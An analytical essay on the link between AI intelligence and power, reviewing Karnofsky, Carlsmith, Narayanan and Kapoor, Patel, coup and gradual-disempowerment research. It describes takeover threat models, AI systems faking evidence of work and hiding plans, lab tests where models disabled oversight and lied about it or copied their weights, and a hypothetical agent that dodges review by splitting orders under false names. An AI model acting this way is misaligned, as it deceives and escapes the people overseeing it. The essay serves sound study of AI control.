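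Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing it would take to train and to run an AI that could transform the world. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer.

- Training the system takes 10^30 FLOP.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second.
- The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
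- A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years.

The developer could run about 300 million copies for one year instead of one copy for 300 million years. Karnofsky assumes that each copy can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. The copies would outnumber Google's employees by more than 1,000 to one and equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, so their numbers might soon reach billions.

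The result depends on the ratio of the training cost to the running cost. Karnofsky's figure for the running cost is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. If running a copy cost ten times as much and training cost the same, the developer could run 30 million copies for a year. He says that using all of her central estimates would give more copies, but at a later date. His argument can still hold despite errors of this size, provided that training a system remains vastly more expensive than running it.

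It is harder to say how much power the copies would have. Karnofsky notes that they would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1. But the power of the armed forces depends at least as much on ships, aircraft and bases as on the number of people. The copies would start with no equipment and would run on servers that their owners could switch off.

Karnofsky replies that people would probably do most of the work of making AI powerful, because it would be profitable. Companies would run huge numbers of copies and use them in management, in factories and perhaps in military drones. The AI systems would mostly behave well while they waited for a good opportunity, as rebels often do before a revolution. They would then need a "headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and build equipment. Human allies might rent it for them in return for a promise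 of good treatment later. Or the systems might stay on a company's own servers and fake evidence that they were working for it.

He compares this to a vast population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the Internet. The comparison makes it hard to dismiss AI just because it has no body. But unlike those people, the copies would first have to secure computers of their own.

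One objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so their systems would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if the systems shared goals that conflicted with ours and cooperated against us, since only the total numbers and resources on each side would matter. Copies of a single model might well cooperate, but it is less clear that systems from rival companies would, and Karnofsky assumes they do. Carlsmith leaves this open, and thinks a misaligned system might have to compete with other misaligned systems as well as with people.

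Karnofsky also considers a world in which people are cautious and run only a few copies of an AI. That leaves much computing power for an escaped system to use, which Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that broke into enough servers could copy itself, make money and recruit helpers. In this scenario, the AI needs to be good at hacking, one of the abilities on Bostrom's list, before it can exist in large numbers.

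### The list in the International AI Safety Report

A more recent list appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce. They use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They name seven relevant capabilities and say that the list is not exhaustive:

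- **Agentic capabilities:** acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, delegating tasks and using many kinds of tools.
- **Deception:** systematically producing false beliefs in others.
- **Theory of mind:** inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning.
- **Situational awareness:** using information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that someone is testing it.
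- **Oversight evasion:** getting around monitoring or disabling it.
- **Persuasion:** convincing others to do or believe certain things.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself.

Most of Bostrom's superpowers are ways to gain strength, whereas several of these seven capabilities are ways to avoid being stopped. The seven do not include technology research or economic productivity, which are both on Bostrom's list. A system with only these seven might be very hard to shut down and still have little effect on the world.

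Experts do not agree on which combination of capabilities would be enough, or at what level. In a February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but far below the level that loss of control would require. In laboratory tests, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In another test, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Such judgements go out of date quickly. By the report's figures, the length of task that AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

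Bengio and colleagues do not claim that these capabilities would be sufficient. A system must also have a *harmful propensity*, a tendency to use its capabilities in ways that undermine control, whether because it is misaligned or because someone instructs it to. People must also deploy it in an environment that gives it the opportunity. The report lists three features of that environment: how critical the surrounding systems are, what access the AI has, and what permissions it has. The manufacturing company changed the access and permissions between its three deployments of one model.

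### What a list of abilities leaves out

Carlsmith's definition of "advanced capability" risks being circular in the same way as defining intelligence by success, because the term already contains part of the conclusion. The definition doesn't show whether skill at research or persuasion would give an AI the power it gives people. A brilliant strategist becomes powerful when an army gives her a command or a party makes her its leader, but an AI with the same talent might get neither position.

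Carlsmith can reply that he uses the definition only to pick out systems worth worrying about. He leaves the question of whether those systems would succeed to separate premises, and he calls the step from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial". This answers the charge of circularity against his argument as a whole, but it doesn't defend arguments that move straight from "the system has advanced capability" to "the system can take over".

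Bostrom's definition accounts for opposition by requiring a superpower to exceed the abilities of everyone else combined. It has a different weakness, which is that evidence that an AI has a superpower is very hard to get. A test in which an AI beats the best human hacker doesn't show that it can beat the world's combined defences. Carlsmith cites the researcher Eric Drexler's distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers". An AI has a supercapability if it performs far above any existing level, and a superpower only if this puts it ahead of everyone else. Its opponents could have supercapabilities too, since they may use their own AI to find and repair the vulnerabilities it could exploit.

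Another objection is that a list of abilities doesn't show what an AI has access to. Defenders of the view reasonably answer that hacking, persuasion and earning money are all ways of gaining access. But each requires some access to begin with. A hacker needs a connection to the target, a persuader needs a listener, and a trader needs an account and a market that accepts its orders.

People can also take away that starting point. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant imagines a trading AI that gathers trillions of dollars. Another replies that the world would shut down its stock markets and make buyers come to the trading floor in person and sign on paper before it let a single actor become so dominant. That would shut the AI out of the markets, even though its trading ability hadn't changed.

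An AI's ability also affects whether people would notice what it was doing in time to act. Carlsmith includes secrecy among the factors that determine whether power-seeking succeeds, and observes that a strategically sophisticated system is less likely to make attempts that will probably fail. An AI might, for example, spread its trades across thousands of accounts and stop well before anyone would close a market. Larger plans are harder to hide, though, because laboratories and factories are conspicuous. Several of Carlsmith's other factors, including computing power, money and human labour, are resources that the system would have to obtain. He thinks that an AI could control infrastructure much more easily if the infrastructure needed no human workers, and that people may have automated much more of it for their own reasons by the time anyone can build APS systems.

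## The view that power comes from tools, institutions and authority

The third of the four positions is that an AI's power depends more on outside factors, such as the resources on Carlsmith's list, than on its own abilities. On this view, people became powerful by building tools and organizations, and an AI system without either would have little power however well it reasoned.

The claim that power and intelligence are different things is about concepts, and it does not imply that highly intelligent AI systems will not become powerful. That is a forecast, which needs its own evidence. Education and wealth are different things too, yet education often leads to wealth. The writers discussed here all distinguish power from intelligence, but they disagree about what more intelligent AI will bring.

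### Tools and human power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, with people and organizations staying in control. They think debates about AI risk should focus on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than on intelligence. In their view, humanity gained its power through tools, not biological changes. For example, a farmer with a tractor can plough far more land than her ancestors could, though her brain is no better than theirs.

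This definition covers "power to" but leaves out "power over". It suits a question about what technology has done for humanity as a whole, but a takeover also depends on how power is divided. The ships and guns that increased humanity's total power also let some people rule others.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion essay from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". If a superintelligence is anything that beats an unaided person at a mental task, a pocket calculator is one because it beats people at arithmetic. If it has to beat people who are using the best available tools, including AI, then every advance in AI may also make those people more capable. If the word means overwhelming power, it no longer describes only the system itself.

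For this reason Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people using AI. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI soon surpasses humanity, objected that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to have brought human abilities to their maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never measured human ability by biology. A trained team with polls and software can forecast an election, which nobody thinks a savanna-dweller brought to the present could do.

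Narayanan and Kapoor still accept that machines beat people at some things. In slides for a talk with the same title as the 2025 essay, Narayanan sorts the limits on human performance into three kinds. Chess has a computational limit, and machines win because they can examine far more positions. Writing has an intrinsic limit, since there may be only so much room for an essay to improve. Medical research has a knowledge limit, because nobody can deduce a fact that the existing data do not contain. Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like chess", and he and Kapoor expect AI to have no large advantage at tasks such as forecasting elections and persuading people to act against their own interests.

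Even if most tasks are unlike chess, a few that are like it could matter a great deal. Finding flaws in software may be one, since a machine can read and test code much faster than a team of people. The comparison with people using AI also assumes that they can trust their AI. If the best system available is misaligned, the people trying to contain it may have to rely on older or weaker systems that they trust more.

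### Keeping capability from becoming power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if AI progress continues, people can prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, because many of the limits on that power "are (and should be) external to those systems". An AI can't remove such limits just by improving its own design. If the invoice-paying model rewrote its own code, for example, it would still have the same 10-million-dollar limit.

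*AI as Normal Technology* also describes controls such as auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers, least privilege and formal verification. None of these requires alignment, the aim of much AI safety research, which means giving systems the goals their developers intend. In the invoice example, least privilege would mean giving the model only the access it needs to pay bills, which rules out renting computers. Monitoring could catch an odd payment as it happened, and an audit could find it afterwards. A circuit breaker would stop all payments if the daily total suddenly jumped, and a fail-safe would keep the money in the account if the connection broke. Engineers could use formal verification to prove mathematically that the payment software around the model obeys a rule, such as never sending money without a matching order.

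Narayanan and Kapoor write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens calls the view of AI as a mere tool, controllable without breakthroughs, "deeply wrong". She also criticizes what she sees as their central inference, that because AI's effects will arrive gradually, AI is continuous with past technologies and therefore normal. She is right that slow adoption would not show that a technology is easy to control. But in their companion essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat their economic and safety arguments as largely separate, and say that a reader can coherently accept one without the other.

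Some of their examples show that capability alone can change very little. Narayanan recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because machines would surpass them within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades, and Narayanan notes that this does not seem to be because radiologists outperform AI at any identified task. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernize. These cases support the claim that organizations are slow to give new systems a role, but they are weaker evidence about a system that takes access without waiting to be given it.

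The sharpest disagreement is about AI that improves itself. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, much as in Bostrom's scenario. The group expects this to produce models so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about what AI cannot do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems, so better technical design can't overcome them.

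Which side is right depends on what enforces each limit. A better-designed AI can't abolish a bank's duty to check its customers' identities, but it might forge a passport that passes the check. That limit is external to the AI, but whether it holds depends on how the checkers' skill compares with the forger's. By contrast, the AI can't speed up a cell culture much, either by thinking harder or by forging something. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for limits that come from physics or from access that nobody can fake, and weaker for rules that a person or program has to enforce against an able opponent.

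Narayanan and Kapoor hold that power is not the same as intelligence, and they predict that people can keep AI systems from gaining dangerous power as they become more capable. They present this view as a prescription as well as a prediction, so part of it will come true only if people follow their advice. Under least privilege, a model with less access can do less of the work its deployer bought it for. A company will also feel some pressure to let its AI pay suppliers without human approval if a rival does so.

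Their concern about power also affects which remedies they reject. Narayanan argues that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power and make society less resilient. If power comes mainly from institutions, letting only a few of them hold advanced AI could create the danger it was meant to prevent. Someone who thinks a single escaped system could defeat everyone would weigh those risks differently.

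### Authority and trust

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) begins with a conversation in which Patel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes the point and adds that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

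The Stalin example works better against Patel's wording than against the more careful definitions that resemble it. Legg and Hutter's score sums performance over all computable environments, so it covers far more than the one environment in which Stalin had a secret police. Yudkowsky divides results by resources, and few people have had more resources than Stalin. Both definitions can therefore deny that he was a genius, but only if his office and his police don't count as part of his intelligence.

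Intelligence could instead mean skill with abstract concepts, but Patel observes that the most powerful people aren't the most skilled at this. He suggests that extreme power may correlate even less with this skill than with height, though he offers no figures. He thinks games like Go and Diplomacy have misled people. In Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, players start with roughly equal forces, unlike people in real politics, so the result depends heavily on how well they reason and negotiate.

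Patel's own explanation is that power comes mostly from "having the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate with you". Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives its president a great deal of authority. This explains why a physicist who is smarter than every member of a cabinet cannot give any of them orders. But it leaves out how Trump became president, and intelligence may have helped him do so.

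Patel thinks intelligence matters more to groups than to individuals, because clever people make the people around them more productive. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Patel credits Britain's many people like him with helping it build a global empire. He expects the same with AI, with automated firms outcompeting everyone else "in normal capitalist ways" and no single AI needing to outthink the rest of the world.

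Patel accepts that power is not intelligence but still expects AI to bring a large shift in power. He grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But developers currently make AI systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks skill at those tasks is only weakly linked to power. Firms that beat everyone else would still be very powerful, whether their success came from one brilliant machine or a million ordinary ones.

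### Why Patel's argument is only partly reassuring

One reader of Patel's essay asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Charisma, appetite for power and tolerance of risk help people reach the top, but that doesn't make intelligence unimportant. The best basketball player in a league is seldom the tallest, yet height still helps a great deal. Patel's examples are also all people at the very top, so they can't show how much intelligence contributed to getting there, or what a mind far beyond the human range could do.

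A second reader accepts Patel's point about groups but draws a more worrying conclusion, arguing that a single AI is already a collective because it can copy itself, transfer memories and share its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). AI systems also face fewer barriers when communicating with each other than with people. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would be a collective of this kind.

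A reply posted with the essay on the EA Forum adds that power among humans requires several talents that rarely occur together. A brilliant physicist may be socially inept. Trump has authority, but in the writer's view he has little sense of what physics and technology would let him do with it. Societies therefore have to bring people with different talents together and get them to cooperate. The writer suggests that one AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skills, and that thousands of nearly identical copies of it could pursue a common goal.

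Patel's example of Trevithick strengthens this reply. If a country full of capable engineers can outcompete its neighbours, a data centre full of capable AI engineers might too. But Britain also had coal, ports, a navy and courts that enforced contracts. Copying an AI provides labour and perhaps coordination, but none of those things. It also doesn't provide authority, since banks could still refuse the signature of a thousand copies that agreed perfectly.

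An automated firm could avoid part of that problem. The law already lets companies own property, sign contracts and sue, and customers rarely know who makes a company's decisions. AI systems running a company could use its legal status without being recognized as persons themselves. They would still depend on the company's human owners and directors, who could dismiss them, at least while those people knew enough to run the business another way.

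### Markets and bureaucracies

*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi 2026) gives a fuller account of how large numbers of people act together. It draws on Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and the study of organizations, who stressed how little information any one person can process. Markets, bureaucracies and democracy compensate for this limit. Farrell, a political scientist, and Shalizi, a statistician, call them *social technologies*, meaning systematic ways of reorganizing relationships among people.

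Social technologies work by discarding detail. A price reduces everything about producing a ton of copper to a single number, so a buyer needs to know nothing else about the mine. Such simplifications also affect who gains and who loses. Nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades, which let people trade it across the country without inspecting every load. The owners of grain elevators, the buildings where it was stored, could then mix poor grain with just enough good grain for the mixture to pass at a higher grade. Farmers felt that the owners were stealing from them but struggled to fight a system that looked merely technical. The owners did not need to be cleverer than the farmers, because they controlled the grain at the point where its grade set its price.

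Farrell and Shalizi regard a large language model as a new social technology that connects its users with the many people who wrote its training text. They consider it a category error to think of large models as developing into self-motivated agents. If they are right, the takeover argument fails at its fourth step, because there is no agent to pursue a misaligned goal. They support their view mainly with an account of how language models work and how institutions behave. Someone who thinks developers are already turning models into agents that act over time will want more evidence.

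Farrell and Shalizi mainly argue against the idea that AI will soon replace bureaucracy. Bullock, Hammond and Krier suggested in 2025 that a single vast AI system might be able to complete every task an administration requires. Farrell and Shalizi respond that much of an official's work is choosing between aims that have no common scale. The Work Projects Administration, a US agency during the Depression, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. Officials could use more computing to estimate the effects of each policy, but not to decide how much of one aim to give up for the other.

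Officials also have their own interests. China's leaders have rewarded provincial officials according to figures such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders turned to reports written by language models, their subordinates could doctor the documents that the models read. Officials might therefore still control much of what a ruler with excellent AI saw.

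These are good reasons to doubt that AI will give anyone effortless control over a state. They are weaker reasons to doubt that a takeover is possible, since human governments have all of these problems and govern anyway. Simon himself thought that people and organizations usually settle for solutions that are good enough. An organization run by AI systems would only have to do better than its competitors, not weigh every trade-off perfectly.

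An organization of AI systems might have some advantages over human organizations. Farrell and Shalizi report that differences in terminology between branches of the US military can cause serious coordination failures, and they think language models are very well suited to translating between the branches. Copies of one model might need no translation. A large enough group of copies would still need summaries, because no copy could read everything the others produced, and these summaries would leave things out, as human ones do. The AI systems would therefore need something like a bureaucracy, with blind spots that people opposing them might be able to exploit.

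Farrell and Shalizi are more cautious about the future than either Patel or Narayanan and Kapoor. They say that nobody knows whether powerful AI will make societies much more vulnerable to authoritarian rule. Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies using language models will be less easy to control than critics fear and supporters hope. They hold that large-scale power depends on institutions, but they do not claim that AI will leave the distribution of that power unchanged. They mainly ask social scientists and computer scientists to study how it changes.

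### Handing authority to machines

If power comes from authority, an institution can make even a mediocre AI powerful by giving it authority or no longer questioning its recommendations. Farrell and Shalizi quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who predicted in 2025 that managers will say "jump" and perhaps millions of agents will ask "how high?" Ball was describing obedient machines, but he went further in a 2026 report, which Farrell and Shalizi also cite, and predicted "AI as governments".

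*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, raises a similar concern. In an interview, Narayanan seemed to the writer to foresee AI systems that chief executives could defer to on most or all of the big decisions in running a company, and the writer finds it hard to call that normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organizations, and people's work to consist increasingly of controlling AI. Both descriptions could fit the same company if its executives had formal control of the AI but approved whatever it recommended.

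Some institutions are already considering using AI systems to check their own staff. According to Farrell and Shalizi, a senior US defence official wants Pentagon employees to use AI agents to compare proposed actions with the national defence strategy. Such an agent would only give advice, but if superiors rejected every plan it criticized, it would have something close to a veto, even though no law gave it one. Writers on *gradual disempowerment* fear that many small changes of this kind could add up to a loss of human control.

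Institutions can also cut staff to make way for AI before it can do their work. Farrell or Shalizi asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the US government, whether firing large numbers of expert employees would harm national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor's controls depend on people who can tell when a system has made a mistake. An agency can quickly cancel an AI's access, but if it has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, it may have nobody to take over.

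## The view that an AI system's power belongs to those who deploy it

When a company lets an AI system pay its suppliers, the company has chosen the system, written its instructions and opened its account, and can close the account at any time. People who hold the fourth view of intelligence and power conclude that whatever the system does with the money is an exercise of the company's power. On this view, a more intelligent system makes its deployer more powerful, much as faster ships make a navy more powerful. If this is right, the third step of the takeover argument is wrong about who gains power. Capable AI would give power to the people who control it, and the danger would depend on who they are and what they want.

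### Task, access and authority

Several parties usually share control of an AI system. The developer trains the model and can alter or retire it. The owner of the business that uses it supplies the money and the legal standing to sign contracts, and an employee gives it daily instructions. Each can withdraw something the system needs, so saying that its power belongs to people does not settle which people hold it.

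Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates what an agent can do and has access to from what it should currently be allowed to do. He designs software that keeps an agent's authority under a ceiling set by its principal, the person or organization on whose behalf it acts. Suppose a firm tests a trading agent in calm markets and lets it trade on its own, and then the market crashes. The agent has the same model, strategy and passwords as the day before, but the tests did not cover these conditions. Shajari's software would reduce the agent's authority, perhaps limiting it to smaller trades, trades that a person approves, or recommendations. A final check would stop any order already in the queue from reaching the broker, because the order's approval would carry the version number of the agent's earlier authority. New evidence could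 later restore the agent's authority, but never above the ceiling.

Here the AI system's authority shrinks while its capability stays the same, and people or their software make the decision. However, Shajari tested the design only with a simulated broker, and the last check protects only transactions that have to pass through it.

He also explains why a deployer who copies a clerk's permissions to an agent gives it more freedom than the clerk had in practice. A clerk who may approve refunds of up to 500 dollars will probably hesitate over the fortieth refund to the same customer, because she senses that something is wrong or fears for her job. An agent has no career to protect and may not notice anything odd.

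Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, considers what happens to power inside an organization that adopts such agents. He starts from Max Weber's distinction between the formal right to give an order and the probability that people will obey it. The two often diverge, as when an assistant whom everyone consults decides more than the director who signs the forms. An agent that only pursues its assigned objective has no interest in building up such influence. Shariff argues that it is still not neutral, because it is "a perfect instrument" for whoever controls its objective, its permitted actions and the data from which it works out what it may do.

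Such a person may be quite junior. One of Shariff's examples, taken from earlier research on organizational rules, is a treasurer who pays invoices but needs a department head's consent above 500 dollars. If software enforces the rule, an engineer can remove most of the department heads' control over spending by changing 500 to 50,000 in the settings. Shariff warns against leaving these choices to vendors' defaults and individual engineers. He wants auditors from outside the technology department to examine them, and admits that this would limit a role he has a professional interest in holding.

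Shariff's argument assumes that the agent has no aims beyond the ones people gave it. The fourth step of the takeover argument is that this assumption is false, so pointing out that an obedient agent would be an instrument does not refute that step. But he gives a good reason to think that obedience alone would not make powerful AI safe.

### How obedient AI could help a small group seize power

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) says the fear of AI escaping human control has distracted people from the question of "who controls those who control the AI". He retells a cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt solves America's problems in return for the state of Ohio, and ends up with supreme executive power over the country. Carvalho suggests that the yogurt stands for the economic and political elite that AI could create, rather than for AI itself, as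 most viewers would assume.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how a very small group, or even one person, might use AI to take over a country. They begin with the fact that today even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to use the weapons, officials have to run the government and workers have to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. AI that could do all these jobs would remove that protection, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see three ways in which a group could exploit this:

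- **Open loyalty.** Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them alone. A head of state might insist that military systems put his orders first, whatever the law says, and rivalry with other countries might rush the armed forces into accepting them.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company has its AI systems build a next generation that covertly serves him, and that generation builds the one after. Eventually the army buys robots that pass its security tests and later carry out a coup.
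- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its skill at weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion against opponents who have nothing comparable.

After the coup, strikes and civil disobedience would have much less effect, since machines could do the strikers' work. The new rulers could even replace the people who had helped them.

The AI systems in this account never seek power. They do what someone tells them to do, and the coup is more likely to succeed the more closely their goals match that person's. Alignment does not protect against such a coup, because the developer may be the one planning it.

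The open route requires a good deal of power at the start. Only someone who already runs a government or an army can order it to replace its staff, and the staff, the courts and the legislature can object while they still have influence. The argument is therefore strongest if institutions replace people for ordinary reasons, such as cost or competition, before anyone plans a coup, because a later president would then inherit an army that could not refuse orders.

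Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and having AI systems themselves follow rules against misuse. A military system that refused to help with a coup would serve the same purpose as a soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd. It would also be a less perfect instrument for the people who deployed it, because it would refuse some of their orders.

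Carvalho's scenario extends beyond coups. He argues that throughout history, the owners of capital and workers have needed each other, and that once AI ends this dependence, elites lose their reason to pay for public education or a basic income. The leading AI companies could also bring a country to a standstill, much as a general strike does, by denying it access to their systems. He presents all this as a tail risk, unlikely but catastrophic, and the companies' power to do this depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up.

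A commenter on the post about *AI-enabled coups* doubts that the human plotters would stay in charge. Anyone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust it to carry out the seizure and can't easily use people to control it at the same time, so a misaligned system would have an excellent opportunity to take power itself. The commenter adds that if the plotters did end up in charge, that would be some evidence that alignment was working.

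### Whether AI systems can be actors

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, reject the view that AI is only a means by which people exercise power. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. They compare these systems to companies, which the law came to treat as actors because everyone was already negotiating with them and responding to their decisions. They do not claim that AI is conscious or deserves rights.

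Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count an entity as an actor if others must organize their behaviour around what it does, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or override it. When a fraud-detection system flags a payment and the bank freezes the customer's account, they say, the bank is responding to another actor's decision. Markets fail the test because they have no boundaries or decisions of their own. The researchers also list AI's forms of economic power, including "autonomous procurement", in which a system buys things itself.

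Their criterion seems to count too many things as having power. Drivers plan around traffic lights, treat a red light as an instruction and can't override it, but the power over traffic belongs to the authority that sets the timing. Whether a system can be bypassed also depends on who is trying, since a customer can't get around a bank's fraud detection but the bank can switch it off.

One of Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' own cases supports this view. During the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, the UK government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled. The students had to live with the results until a public outcry forced the government to drop the algorithm and use teachers' assessments. The algorithm had large effects on students but no power to resist the government. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe AI's legitimacy as "entirely derivative", meaning that people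 accept AI only because they accept the people and institutions that rely on it.

Their stronger argument is that removing a system becomes very disruptive once an organization has redesigned its procedures around it and trained its staff to work with it. They report that a fraud-detection system at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims, and that public criticism made the department pause parts of it. But they say the underlying logic is still embedded in how the department administers welfare. A deployer that depends on a system in this way keeps the right to withdraw its authority but may find that right very hard to use.

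### Losing power when nothing seizes it

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe what could happen if this kind of dependence spread through a whole society. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human work and thought to function. They think people overlook the second reason.

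In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy and payments for labour about 60 percent. Most people have money to buy coffee because someone needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, people lose their wages, and businesses have less reason to produce what they want. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers a reason to educate people and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and the same could happen in a state that lived on taxes from AI companies. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideologies that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideologies.

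No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. A firm that insists on human approval for every investment or choice of supplier will lose business to firms that don't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence will worry about rivals that move faster. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the drift can occur even while each AI system faithfully pursues the goals it was given. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would rely on AI to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean.

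People also can't count on one part of society to correct another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens who have lost their jobs, those citizens have an income, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. The state, rather than the economy, must then be kept aligned with their interests. Kulveit and colleagues consider a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but no longer steer the economy, and a worse one, in which AI companies and their machines outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

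It is hard to say whose power this is, because each company controls its own AI but none controls the combined result. Similarly, a skipper in a fishing fleet controls her own boat but not whether the cod survive, and if she stays in port, she loses her catch without saving the fish. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, and not caused by any single agent or event.

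Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that societies would resist this. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it down, such as organized opposition. People also respond to what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives.

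Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that AI surveillance could let a state stop protests before they had any effect. Strikes and mass protests have worked largely because employers and governments needed the people taking part. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early stages, when people still have that leverage. It makes gradual disempowerment less likely but doesn't show that the opposition would win.

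### Four tests on a procurement agent

Four questions help to decide whether power exercised through an AI system belongs to the system or to the people behind it:

- **Goals:** Whose goals does the action serve?
- **Stopping:** Who can stop it at a cost they would accept?
- **Contribution:** Who could have done it without the other?
- **Conflict:** When the system and its deployer want different things, which of them gets its way?

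Suppose the manufacturing company gives an agent 10 million dollars a year to buy steel, bearings and packaging. The budget is the same in three versions of the story.

At first the agent obeys. It finds a cheaper supplier of bearings, and when the purchasing manager says she prefers the old one, it switches back. She still has two buyers who could take over its work tomorrow.

In the second version, the buyers left years ago, and the agent handles 4,000 contracts that nobody else understands. Removing it would halt production for several weeks and cost $9 million. It now pays about $1 million a year more than a good human team would, so removing it would take nine years to pay off, and the company leaves it in place.

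In the third version, the company tells the agent to stop buying from a certain steelmaker. The agent keeps buying, splitting the orders into amounts too small to trigger a review and recording them under another supplier's name.

| Test | Obedient | Too costly to remove | Acting against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | The company's | The company's, served badly | The agent's own, or those of someone who tampered with it |
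| Stopping | The company, within minutes | The company, but only for 9 million dollars | The company, once it notices |
| Contribution | The company, more slowly | Neither | The company; the agent needed its account and its name |
| Conflict | The company | The company, on orders that it checks | The agent, until someone notices |

The obedient agent has no power of its own by any of the four tests. Small suppliers may well feel at its mercy, but the company holds the power over them. Shariff would add that whoever wrote the agent's instructions holds some of this power.

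The company has clearly lost power by the second version, but the agent hasn't necessarily gained it. Manufacturers also depend on furnaces they couldn't afford to replace, and nobody thinks the furnaces have power over them. If another firm supplies the agent, that firm may be the one that has gained power, because it can raise its fees a lot before the company would save money by leaving. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would probably call the agent an actor at this point, because their criterion tests for dependence and not for who can exploit it.

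The agent has power against its deployer only in the third version, much as some AI agents in 2026 used access that nobody had granted them. The contribution test is misleading here because it points to the company, which supplied the means but forbade the purchases. The conflict test shows who was directing those means. The goals test still matters, since a rival, or the steelmaker itself, might have planted a secret loyalty in the agent, and the power would then belong to whoever planted it.

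The disobedient agent's power is also limited. It lasts only until someone notices and the bank freezes the account, and until then the agent can spend only what is left of the 10 million dollars. To take over, AI systems would have to keep winning such conflicts even after people had noticed and used everything they had to stop them.

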